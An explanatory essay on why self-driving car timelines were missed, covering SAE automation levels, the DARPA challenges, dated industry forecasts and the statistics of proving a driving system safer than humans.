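# Self-driving car timelines and what their failure says about forecasting AI

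## What counts as a self-driving car, and how a forecast of one can be scored

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software, using sensors, steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. Carmakers, technology companies and their investors have put large sums into such cars. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, cites an estimate of more than 100 billion US dollars in venture capital by 2021. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in parts of several American and Chinese cities, but nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere.

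People who argue about how fast artificial intelligence will advance often cite self-driving cars as the standard example of an overestimated capability, because well-known people attached dates to their forecasts and the dates passed. According to *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars* in Communications of the ACM, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted fully autonomous Teslas by the end of 2021 after similar predictions in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

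The lesson about AI depends on exactly what the forecasters got wrong. The software may be unable to handle a junction, it may handle the junction 999 times in 1,000, or it may work but be part of a product that nobody wants to pay for. The last of these failures has little to do with AI. The vocabulary makes them hard to tell apart. SAE International, the engineers' association whose terms most regulators borrow, discourages the word "self-driving". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that some people use the word for a car with no driver present, others for a car whose occupants are not doing the driving, and others for a car in which software does any part of the driving. The last meaning would include cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, which dealers were selling long before the famous forecasts.

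### How an automated car drives

When a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian stands at the curb looking at her phone, its cameras record the scene and its radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Most self-driving cars also have lidar, which does something similar with laser light and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Aurora, which develops automated trucks, told Communications of the ACM that its lidar reaches about 400 metres and measures the speed of objects directly, which gives a heavy truck more time to brake.

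Many systems also carry a detailed map. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, records lane markers, signs, traffic lights, curbs and crosswalks in advance. Its cars combine satellite positioning with live sensor data to work out where they are.

Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, such as a pedestrian standing still half a metre from the road. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal because later stages work only with what is on the list. In one Tesla crash, the cameras failed to pick out the white side of a truck against a bright sky.

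The software must then predict whether the pedestrian will wait or step out without looking, and assign some probability to each. Human drivers settle such cases by eye contact and small movements. Gustav Markkula, who models road-user behaviour at the University of Leeds, told the same magazine around 2022 that automated systems still lacked a good enough implicit understanding of people to do this. Waymo tried to improve its predictions through practice, and by then had logged more than 20 million miles of real driving and 20 billion in simulation.

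Planning software picks a path and a speed that leave room for both outcomes, so the car slows, and a control program converts the plan into steering and braking. This cycle repeats many times a second. Some developers now train a single neural network to do several of these stages together, but the work is the same. SAE International calls this work the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

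### Levels of automation and the operating domain

SAE International sorts systems into six levels according to who does which part of that task.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment, as with emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
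| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to events, supervises |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing; any occupant is a passenger |
| 5 | Full automation | As Level 4, but wherever and whenever a typical driver could reasonably drive | Nothing |

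The "set conditions" are the system's operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day the developer designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that drives itself only in daytime, on named roads between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has such a domain. Level 5 has none, though SAE International doesn't expect a Level 5 system to drive in conditions that a human driver couldn't handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

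A level of automation means little unless the domain is also specified. Airport shuttles and people movers on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" that didn't specify a domain was therefore already true when it was made. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to build than a Level 4 shuttle on a closed track.

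A level records what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it performs, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road that it cannot manage. Forecasts stated in levels are therefore awkward to score, because a company can reach a level in good faith by stating its intentions, so these forecasts also need to specify something observable.

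Popular accounts use the terms even more loosely. The Conversation describes Level 4 as a car that drives itself most of the time and counts only Level 5 as truly driverless, but under SAE International's definitions a Level 4 taxi can be driverless on every trip within its domain. Carmakers sell hands-free systems as "Level 2+", though SAE International bans fractional levels to prevent such labels. The person behind the wheel of a Level 2+ car is still the driver, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) says this is much of the appeal for manufacturers, who become liable for the driving at Level 3 and above.

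### The people who stay involved

Companies test new systems with a safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat who can take over at any moment. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing in the state. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of its revised rules, requires the test driver to hold the right class of licence, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. Some companies seat a safety monitor elsewhere in the car who can stop it. Outside observers learn less from these rides than they might expect, because a trip on which the employee prevented a crash looks uneventful.

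Engineers call it a disengagement when a human takes over during testing or the automated system is switched off. For years the press compared companies by miles per disengagement, which is a poor measure because a cautious safety driver produces more disengagements than a bold one, and a city centre produces more than an empty suburb. In California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, officials supported replacing disengagement reports, citing heavy over-reporting of routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety. The rules California adopted in April 2026, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus instead on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck.

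A car with no employee inside may still rely on people elsewhere. In remote assistance, staff give the car information or advice when its software cannot resolve a situation, but the software still does the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane; a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and clears the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance in real time. SAE International does not count this as automation, so an empty driver's seat does not prove that a car is self-driving. Vay, a Berlin company, was testing remotely driven cars around 2022.

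SAE International's definition of driverless operation covers only the people on board. Forecasts need a stricter test, under which a car is driverless when no human, in the car or at a remote desk, is responsible for the driving. Sceptics object that a car that needs remote help is not really driving itself. That objection has some force if the car calls for help every few minutes, but much less if calls are rare and the car can stop safely when nobody answers, as Level 4 requires. Remote assistance looks permanent. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE International, has published guidance on training remote assistants and describes their work as an important operational function as services expand. California's new rules also set training and permit requirements for them.

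### Four thresholds, and one forecast scored against each

Forecasters, journalists and critics have used "self-driving cars" for at least four different achievements:

1. A demonstration drive. A car completes a route on public roads with the software driving, usually with an employee ready to take over. One success is enough, and the company picks the route, the weather and the attempt that it shows.
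2. Driverless operation in one place. Cars make ordinary trips within one operating domain, day after day, and no human is responsible for the driving.
3. A paid driverless service in many cities. Members of the public pay for the rides, and the company has repeated the work of mapping, testing and getting permits in one city after another.
4. A car that drives anywhere a person can. This is Level 5.

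Suppose somebody predicted "self-driving cars by 2020" in 2015. If a demonstration drive is enough, the forecast was safe, even conservative. Uber was already sending automated cars to customers in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with employees in the front seats.

If the standard is driverless operation in one place, the forecast came true just in time. Waymo offered driverless taxi rides in the Phoenix area in 2020, the first company in the world to do so at Level 4, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a briefing on the SAE levels by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. If "by 2020" is read strictly as before the year began, the forecaster would have to rely on Waymo's driverless tests in the same suburbs, which started on a small scale in November 2017.

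If the forecast meant a paid driverless service in many cities, it was wrong, because only one metropolitan area had such a service and it took several more years to spread to others. How far off the forecast was depends on whether "many" means five cities or fifty, which the forecaster did not say. If the forecast meant a car that can drive anywhere a person can, known as Level 5, it has still not come true. Kommersant reports that no system had reached that level by the start of 2026.

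So an optimist who points to Phoenix and a critic who points to the car in his own driveway can both have their facts right. The fair way to score a forecast is by its own wording, where that wording is precise enough. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that by 2021 most rides on Lyft's network would be in self-driving vehicles. That forecast gave a date and a quantity that could be checked against Lyft's rides, and it was wrong on any reading. Musk's "fully autonomous" leaves more room for argument, though a listener would reasonably have taken it to mean something close to Level 5.

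Progress toward one of the four thresholds may never lead to another. For example, a company could add cities for decades, each with its own map and permit, and never build a car that can drive an unmapped mountain road in sleet.

### Capability, reliability and use

The thresholds involve three separate quantities, and a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about another. Capability is what a system can do at all under stated conditions. Reliability is how often it fails per mile or per trip. Use is how many people ride in it or buy it, and where.

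A demonstration drive is evidence of a car's capability and little else. An estimate reported in The Conversation put the technology for safe automated cars at about 80% developed, with the last 20% increasingly difficult. The percentages have no obvious unit, so they are hard to treat as measurements. The list of remaining problems is more useful: weather, animals on the road and construction sites. A car rarely encounters any one of these, so a demonstration can leave them out, but a daily service has to handle them.

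In 2022, Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, had cars that could drive around San Francisco without anyone in them. The cars also made unplanned stops in traffic lanes and got in the way of fire crews, according to the county's transportation authority, and in several cases Cruise had to send technicians to move them. None of this changed the cars' automation level, so regulators who care about reliability have to write a separate requirement for it, as China's industry ministry did in August 2026. From July 2027, Level 3 and Level 4 systems in China must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

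How widely a driving system is used depends on more than what it can do. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both sold Level 3 systems in Germany, where the law allows a driver to look away from the road while the system is on. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class, even though the permitted speeds have gone up. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make the feature profitable. Level 2 systems, which can do less, have reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles in China, according to the industry ministry. Someone who tracked only sales of Level 3 cars would wrongly conclude that the technology had got worse.

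Forecasts like Zimmer's are the easiest to score, because they can be checked against ride counts, but they are hard to use as evidence about AI. Most Lyft rides could be in self-driving vehicles only if the cars were capable, reliable, legal in most of Lyft's cities and cheaper than a human driver, all by the same date. The miss means that at least one of those conditions was not met, but it doesn't by itself show that the software was the cause.

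## From desert races to dated promises, 2004 to 2017

Zimmer's forecast sounded reasonable to many people in 2016. Over the previous twelve years, automated cars had repeatedly reached milestones earlier than informed observers expected, and some of the engineers behind the new promises had helped build those cars.

### The desert races and the mock city

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought the timetable aggressive. To speed up development, it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, provided it finished in under ten hours.

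Nobody won DARPA's Grand Challenge on 13 March 2004. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to each of the 15 finalists. Two withdrew before the start. Four got no farther than the start area, where one vehicle's brakes locked, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Caltech's vehicle went through a fence and could not get back through it to the road. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, reaching mile 7.4 before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. The Rockefeller Foundation quotes Chris Urmson, who was on that team and later ran Google's self-driving project, as saying that Sandstorm "almost literally burst into flames".

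DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, almost 19 months after the first, over 132 miles of desert in southern Nevada. This time five of the 23 starters finished. Stanford University's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and three more vehicles finished in under ten hours. The fifth, a large truck named TerraMax, stopped at sunset for the safety of the crew following it, idled in the desert overnight, and finished the next day. According to DARPA (2006), a report to Congress, all but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

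The improvement was mostly in software. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the second race was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanley's computers combined laser, camera and radar readings into a map of which ground ahead was drivable, then used it to choose a direction and speed. The Stanford team had a rough version of the whole system running by December 2004 and spent much of the remaining time testing it in the desert, over many hundreds of miles.

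The task was still much narrower than driving. DARPA gave each team the route two hours before the start, launched the vehicles five minutes apart, and sent a crewed vehicle with a remote stop switch behind each one. A robot had to stay on the route and avoid fixed obstacles, with almost no other traffic. DARPA told Congress that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and singled out urban terrain with pedestrians.

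The third race, on 3 November 2007, added some of the traffic conditions missing from the desert races. Eleven teams competed on a 60-mile course through a mock city on a disused air base in Victorville, California. NREC's *Urban Challenge*, an account by the Carnegie Mellon robotics centre that helped build the winner, says vehicles had to obey traffic laws, merge into moving traffic, and handle traffic circles and busy intersections without human help. Six vehicles finished. The winner, a Chevrolet Tahoe named Boss, took just over four hours, according to DARPA, and averaged 14 miles an hour, according to Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*.

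Judges considered speed but also reviewed the cars' data and video to see how well each had driven, and a robot that rolled through stop signs would probably have lost even if it had finished first. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) also describes a slow collision between two of the finishers. Cornell's car, Skynet, had stopped in the road. MIT's car, Talos, came up behind it, classified it as a stationary object and pulled out to pass. As Talos moved back into the lane, Skynet started up again and hit it. Talos had detected Skynet but failed to predict that it might move. The mock city had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so the race barely tested the kind of prediction needed on real streets.

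### The left turn that computers were not supposed to make

In the year of the failed desert race, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) published *The New Division of Labor*, a well-regarded account of which jobs computers would take over. They argued that computers do well at work that people can reduce to rules and badly at work that depends on recognising patterns, such as driving in traffic. A truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and vibrations, and nobody can write down how he turns them into decisions. They wrote of a left turn against oncoming traffic that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour.

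In 2010 Google announced that it had cars driving themselves around California. The left turn became a standard warning against underestimating computers. In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2011) compared the 2004 book with Google's announcement to show how much recent technology had surprised everyone. Frey and Osborne (2013) repeated the comparison in *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk, and argued that truck driving "will soon be automated". They gave no date for trucks, and they said they were looking at technological capability and could not account for all the other factors in a decision to automate.

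Levy and Murnane were less dogmatic than this use of their work suggests. Their opening chapter says that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. They were right that nobody would discover the rules, but wrong to assume that a programmer needed them. Stanley's builders had already used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, to tell drivable ground from obstacles.

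Their critics also made a mistake. Google's demonstration drives had shown that software could make the turn while a trained operator sat ready to take over. But to replace truck drivers, software would have to make the turn every day with nobody watching, and in 2010 no company had evidence that it could.

### Google's thousand miles

Google hired its team largely from the races. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's 2005 entry, started the project in 2009, and Urmson joined from Carnegie Mellon. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, first assigned the team ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each to be driven without human intervention. The team completed the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects, describes a second goal of driving more than 100,000 miles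 on public roads.

The routes included the Golden Gate Bridge and Lombard Street in San Francisco, whose hairpin bends are usually full of tourists. The cars already relied on the kind of detailed map that Waymo uses today. Brad Templeton, a software developer who worked with the team, explains on his home page that a car could work out its position from the map even without satellite navigation. The maps made difficult roads manageable, but the cars could not drive a new road until somebody had mapped it.

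Ten clean runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. A car that needs rescuing at random once every 100 miles on average would be useless as a taxi, but it would still complete a given 100-mile route about 37% of the time, so a team free to try again would usually succeed within three attempts. In 2020, Waymo drew a similar lesson from its old footage, writing that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the real challenge is scaling to millions of safe rides.

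Google announced its self-driving car project in October 2010. Its cars had driven 140,000 miles by then, always with trained operators aboard, LAist reported. The announcement gave no launch date, but it said Google believed the technology could cut the 1.2 million annual road deaths worldwide by as much as half, according to Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010).

Observers close to the engineering remained cautious. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It*, a column from about 2011, acknowledged the milestones but warned that "huge challenges remain". In *ELC*, Edge (2013) reported on a talk by Google engineer Andrew Chatham at a conference of Linux programmers. Google's project had reached 400,000 automated miles, but Edge called it "by no means a finished product".

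### Why the progress invited extrapolation

The longest distance driven in the desert races rose from 7.4 miles to at least 132 in 19 months, doubling about every four and a half months. If it had kept doubling at that rate, a car would have been covering 100 million miles between failures by early 2013, which is roughly how far Americans drive for each road death. Probably few people did this calculation, but anyone who watched both races had seen the two data points it uses.

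The best distances from the 2004 and 2005 races are a poor basis for a trend. Each is one vehicle's result on one day, the courses differed, and neither figure is an average distance between failures. In 2005, the middle-ranked vehicle of the 23 broke down or got stuck after 26 miles, about a fifth of the way. The third race changed the task by moving it to streets. Teams won prizes by solving a series of harder problems, but their results don't form a single trend from desert driving to a taxi service.

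The early faults were also easier to find. The vehicles of 2004 hit walls, jammed their brakes and backed away from bushes. Faults like these ended almost every run, so engineers could see them at once, and fixing one lengthened every later run. Once the common faults are gone, the remaining ones appear in situations that a car meets once in thousands or millions of miles. Engineers have to discover each of these before they can fix it, so further progress needs far more driving than the early gains did.

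People who had just been too pessimistic were not receptive to this. *Computerized Car Is Champ* (Orenstein, 2005) quotes Thrun saying after Stanley's win, "The impossible has been achieved." Crossing the desert had indeed looked impossible a year and a half earlier. The win also hurt sceptics' credibility, since the argument that "this is too hard for computers" had just failed twice. In a later retrospective, *Grand Challenge*, DARPA credits the races with creating a mindset and a research community that made fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty" a decade later.

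### The promises

From 2012, company leaders and officials put dates on their predictions about self-driving cars. The table lists ten of the best-known predictions, with the threshold each most plausibly refers to. Elon Musk made similar predictions for Tesla almost every year.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | You can count on one hand the years until ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Unclear; a supervised ride might satisfy it |
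| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable models with "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 | Unclear; no level or operating domain given |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His team is committed to making sure that his son, aged 11, does not get a driving licence in four and a half years | Late 2019 | Driverless operation, at least where the family lives |
| Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles in commercial use within three years and in mass production within five | 2018 and 2020 | Driverless operation in one place, then more widely |
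| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving" in series production | 2021 | Unclear; the phrase can cover Levels 3 to 5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Paid driverless service; number of cities not given |
| nuTonomy, August 2016 | A commercial robotaxi service in Singapore | 2018 | Driverless operation in one place |
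| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide the majority of Lyft rides across the country | 2021 | Paid driverless service in many cities |
| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, 2016 | Autonomous vehicles operate across the country, and families call one from home to go to work or school | 2021 | Paid driverless service in many cities |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Fleets of robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless service in several cities |

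Baidu is China's largest search company, Mobileye an Israeli maker of camera systems for cars, and nuTonomy a start-up founded by researchers from MIT.

Some of these claims are much narrower than others. NuTonomy named one city. Ford specified the automation level, the controls the car would lack and the business it would serve, and did not claim the car would go everywhere. If Ford missed its date, an observer could measure the delay and ask whether the software, the vehicle or the ride-hailing business had caused it. Zimmer and Foxx predicted a change in how a whole country travels. In his post, Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025, which would require both working self-driving cars and millions of people willing to give up their own.

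None of the ten is an unambiguous promise of Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Critics who cite them as such are attacking a claim that most of the speakers avoided making, though the speakers also avoided ruling it out. Few newspaper readers in 2016 would have understood "fully autonomous" to mean "within an area that we have mapped, in good weather", and the companies gained from that misunderstanding.

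The vaguest promises are the easiest to keep. Brin's five years ran out in September 2017. In April of that year Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, began inviting families in the Phoenix area to take rides with an employee at the wheel. If those families count as ordinary people and their supervised trips count as the experience, Brin was right months early, but his audience in 2012 almost certainly imagined something else.

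Forecasts also differ from targets. Foxx described what he thought would happen, while Urmson described what his team was working towards and Ford announced an "intent". Managers often set dates that they expect to miss about half the time, because people do less work when the date is easy to meet. A missed target is therefore weaker evidence of what the speaker believed than a missed forecast is, though the public can reasonably read a target in a company's press release as a forecast.

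The predicted wait also hardly shrank between 2012 and 2017, as it should have if the industry had been measuring its distance from a fixed goal. Brin gave himself five years in 2012, and BMW, Ford, Zimmer and Foxx each gave themselves about five years in 2016. Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) found more than 30 companies working on the technology and put their most optimistic predictions at three to five years. Carmakers need about five years to develop a new model, which may explain some of these dates. If so, those dates came from production schedules rather than from estimates of when the software would be good enough.

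### The people who disagreed

Several well-placed people said at the time that the dates were wrong, or right only for a small part of what the public expected.

Gill Pratt, who had managed robotics programmes at DARPA and then ran Toyota's research institute, was the bluntest. At the CES technology show in January 2017, he said of the car and computing industries' progress towards Level 5, "We are not even close." He argued that companies would need many more test miles, real and simulated, than anyone had logged, and that people who tolerated tens of thousands of deaths a year from human error would not tolerate the same from machines. A year earlier he had said that the industry's achievements so far had been relatively easy because most driving is easy. He still thought there was a good chance that many manufacturers would have Level 4 cars running in specific locations within a decade.

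Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a much later date. In Scientific American in June 2016, he estimated that a car that could drive itself in every situation would arrive around 2075. He argued that Americans drive for millions of hours between fatal crashes, and that software engineers had no accepted method for showing that a program this complicated was as dependable as a human driver.

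Shladover had also worked to an earlier official deadline. In 1991 Congress asked for an automated road or test track by 1997. His Berkeley programme helped to meet that deadline in full, with a line of cars that drove themselves along a closed stretch of San Diego freeway, guided by magnets in the road surface. Federal support ended soon afterwards, and no such road ever opened to commuters.

Urmson's public position changed within a year. In March 2016, still at Google, he told the South by Southwest festival in Texas that newspapers were predicting that self-driving cars would arrive in anywhere from three to thirty years, and that the honest answer was "a bit of both". He said they would come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and that some other places would wait decades. He could have sincerely meant both this and his earlier promise about his son's licence, if his son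 lived in one of the places the cars would reach early. The 2016 remark is a far better forecast, because it gives a separate date for each kind of place instead of a single date for "self-driving cars".

Other critics pointed to what the cars could not yet do. The journalist Lee Gomes reported in 2014 that Google had prepared detailed maps for only a few thousand of the roughly four million miles of American road, that its cars had not driven in snow, and that they could not tell a crumpled piece of paper from a rock. David Mindell, a historian of technology and engineer at MIT, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy was the wrong goal. In undersea exploration, aviation and spaceflight, he wrote, machines designed to work alone had repeatedly ended up working with people, because that was safer and more useful. Today's robotaxis lend his view some support because they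 rely on remote assistants, although their passengers would probably still consider the cars autonomous.

Most of the dissenters and most of the companies could both have been right. Pratt's "specific locations within a decade" is compatible with a robotaxi in Singapore, but not with the predictions of Zimmer and Foxx, which required the technology to spread across a country in five years. The two sides mainly disagreed about how quickly the technology would spread once it worked in one city. The optimists expected other places to follow quickly, as happens with software that costs nothing to copy. Pratt, Shladover and Urmson expected each new kind of road and weather to require more work.

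Pratt and Shladover had interests too. Toyota was behind several rivals in self-driving and was putting much of its effort into systems that help a human driver, so a long timeline suited it. Shladover had spent decades on automation in which cars cooperate with each other and with equipment in the road, an approach that looks better if cars cannot drive themselves without that help. Their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the promises, but they hold up better, mainly because they gave reasons an outsider could check, while almost nobody who named 2021 explained why it would not take until 2026.

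### Incentives or honest error

Nearly every speaker in the table had something to gain from being believed. Brin spoke at Google's headquarters, where California's governor had come to sign a law that opened the state's roads to automated cars. General Motors announced its 2019 date to investors. Lyft passed most of each fare on to its drivers, and replacing them was the easiest way to explain how it would one day make money. Ford's shares lost more than a third of their value under Mark Fields, the chief executive who made the 2021 promise. In April 2017 Tesla, which sold a tiny fraction as many cars, overtook Ford in market value, and Fields lost his job the next month. Foxx's department was asking Congress for nearly $4 billion to spend on automated vehicles.

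Promised dates also helped companies hire engineers and helped start-ups find buyers. Uber recruited around 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015, and engineers who can choose between employers prefer a project that looks likely to ship. General Motors paid at least $500 million for Cruise in March 2016. Five months later Uber agreed to buy Otto, a truck-automation start-up less than a year old, for a reported $680 million. At these prices, no company wanted to appear slow, and after BMW and Ford had both said 2021, a rival that said 2035 would have looked behind.

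A motive to exaggerate does not prove that anyone did. Frey and Osborne, who were academics with little to gain, made the same mistake. Their agreement is weak evidence, though, because they relied on Google's announcement and so were not an independent check on it. The companies also spent heavily. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in February 2017, which suggests that its management believed in the project. But a board can approve that kind of spending, like a press release, to reassure shareholders that the firm is not being left behind.

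Internal schedules would be better evidence of whether companies believed their public dates or were using them as marketing. At least one company's internal plans have become public. In 2019 TechCrunch reported on court documents from Waymo's trade secrets lawsuit against Uber, which showed that in 2016 Uber had internally projected tens of thousands of self-driving cars by 2019. Uber had none in driverless service that year. The planners weren't trying to impress outside investors with those numbers, but a team competing for internal budget also has reasons to be optimistic, and one company's files can't show what other companies believed.

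Contracts would also help show whether executives believed their forecasts. An executive who believed the 2021 date should have been willing to accept a penalty for being late, or to tie his own pay to the date. Comparing what one person told different audiences would help too. Urmson offers a small test, since his employer and his interests were the same in March 2015 and March 2016. He gave the inspiring version at TED, a conference known for inspiring talks, and the careful version a year later to another large public audience. This suggests that he knew about the difficulties all along and left them out when the occasion called for a simple ending, and that incentives probably didn't dictate everything he said.

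The most likely explanation is that most forecasters believed their dates, and that incentives determined which forecasters the public heard. In 2016, some engineers thought self-driving cars would take until 2035, and some of them said so. But they were less likely to found a company, persuade investors to fund it, or appear in a headline. So the published dates could have been years too early on average even if everyone who gave one believed it.

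## The arithmetic of rare failures

Pratt and Shladover both based their doubts on how rarely people crash. In 2024 Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles and 39,254 people died on the roads, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is one death for every 84 million miles. A car driven nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 380 years to cover that distance.

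A car can drive well for an hour, or even a year, and still be much more dangerous than an ordinary driver. One hour without a failure at 25 miles an hour is good evidence only that the car fails less often than about once every eight miles.

### How rarely people fail

| Event on US roads, 2024 | Rate per 100 million miles | Average distance between events | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.19 | 84 million miles | 7.9 |
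| Person injured | 74 | 1.4 million miles | 6.1 |
| Police-reported crash | 188 | 530,000 miles | 5.7 |

The last column gives reliability in "nines", an engineers' shorthand. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten.

A count of nines means little without a unit, such as junctions or trips. A car that handles 99.9% of junctions has three nines per junction, but on trips with 20 junctions it would fail about one trip in 50. Matching the human death rate over ten-mile trips takes about seven nines per trip. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Such a car would have very little of the value of a full self-driving car, because somebody would still have to sit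 at the wheel on every trip.

The human crash rate is uncertain too, because drivers don't report many minor crashes. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, while the police recorded 6.2 million. Most crashes also involve more than one vehicle. The police-reported crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, so the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. This per-vehicle rate is the fairer comparison for a robotaxi company that counts every crash one of its cars is in.

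Death rates vary widely with the place, the vehicle and the driver. In 2024 Mississippi's was three times that of Massachusetts, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 28 deaths per 100 million miles among motorcyclists and 1.05 among people in passenger cars, and attributes 30% of all road deaths to crashes with a drunk driver. A robotaxi could beat the national average and still be worse than a sober person driving a new car on the same streets. The national average also fell from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, so a car whose own rate stayed the same would have become less safe relative to human drivers.

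### How many miles a proof takes

In April 2016, a few months before BMW, Ford and Zimmer all named 2021, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published *Driving to Safety*. They calculated how far a company would have to drive to prove a self-driving car safe, starting with the easiest case, a fleet with no failures.

Suppose a car fails at random, r times per mile on average. Its chance of covering n miles without a failure is e^(−rn), which shrinks as n grows. After a clean test, either the car is good or it was lucky. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers must drive so far that a car failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of such luck. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1/20 gives

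n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The same formula, with n at 25 miles, gives the figure of one failure in eight miles. Kalra and Paddock applied it to the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

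Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. Over 275 million miles, cars as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average, and only a 5% chance of none. Cars twice as safe would have no deaths about 22% of the time. If one death occurs, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below some limit. The random variation in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so measuring the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Proving a modest improvement takes about as long. If the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do, a fleet needs 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

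| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
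| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

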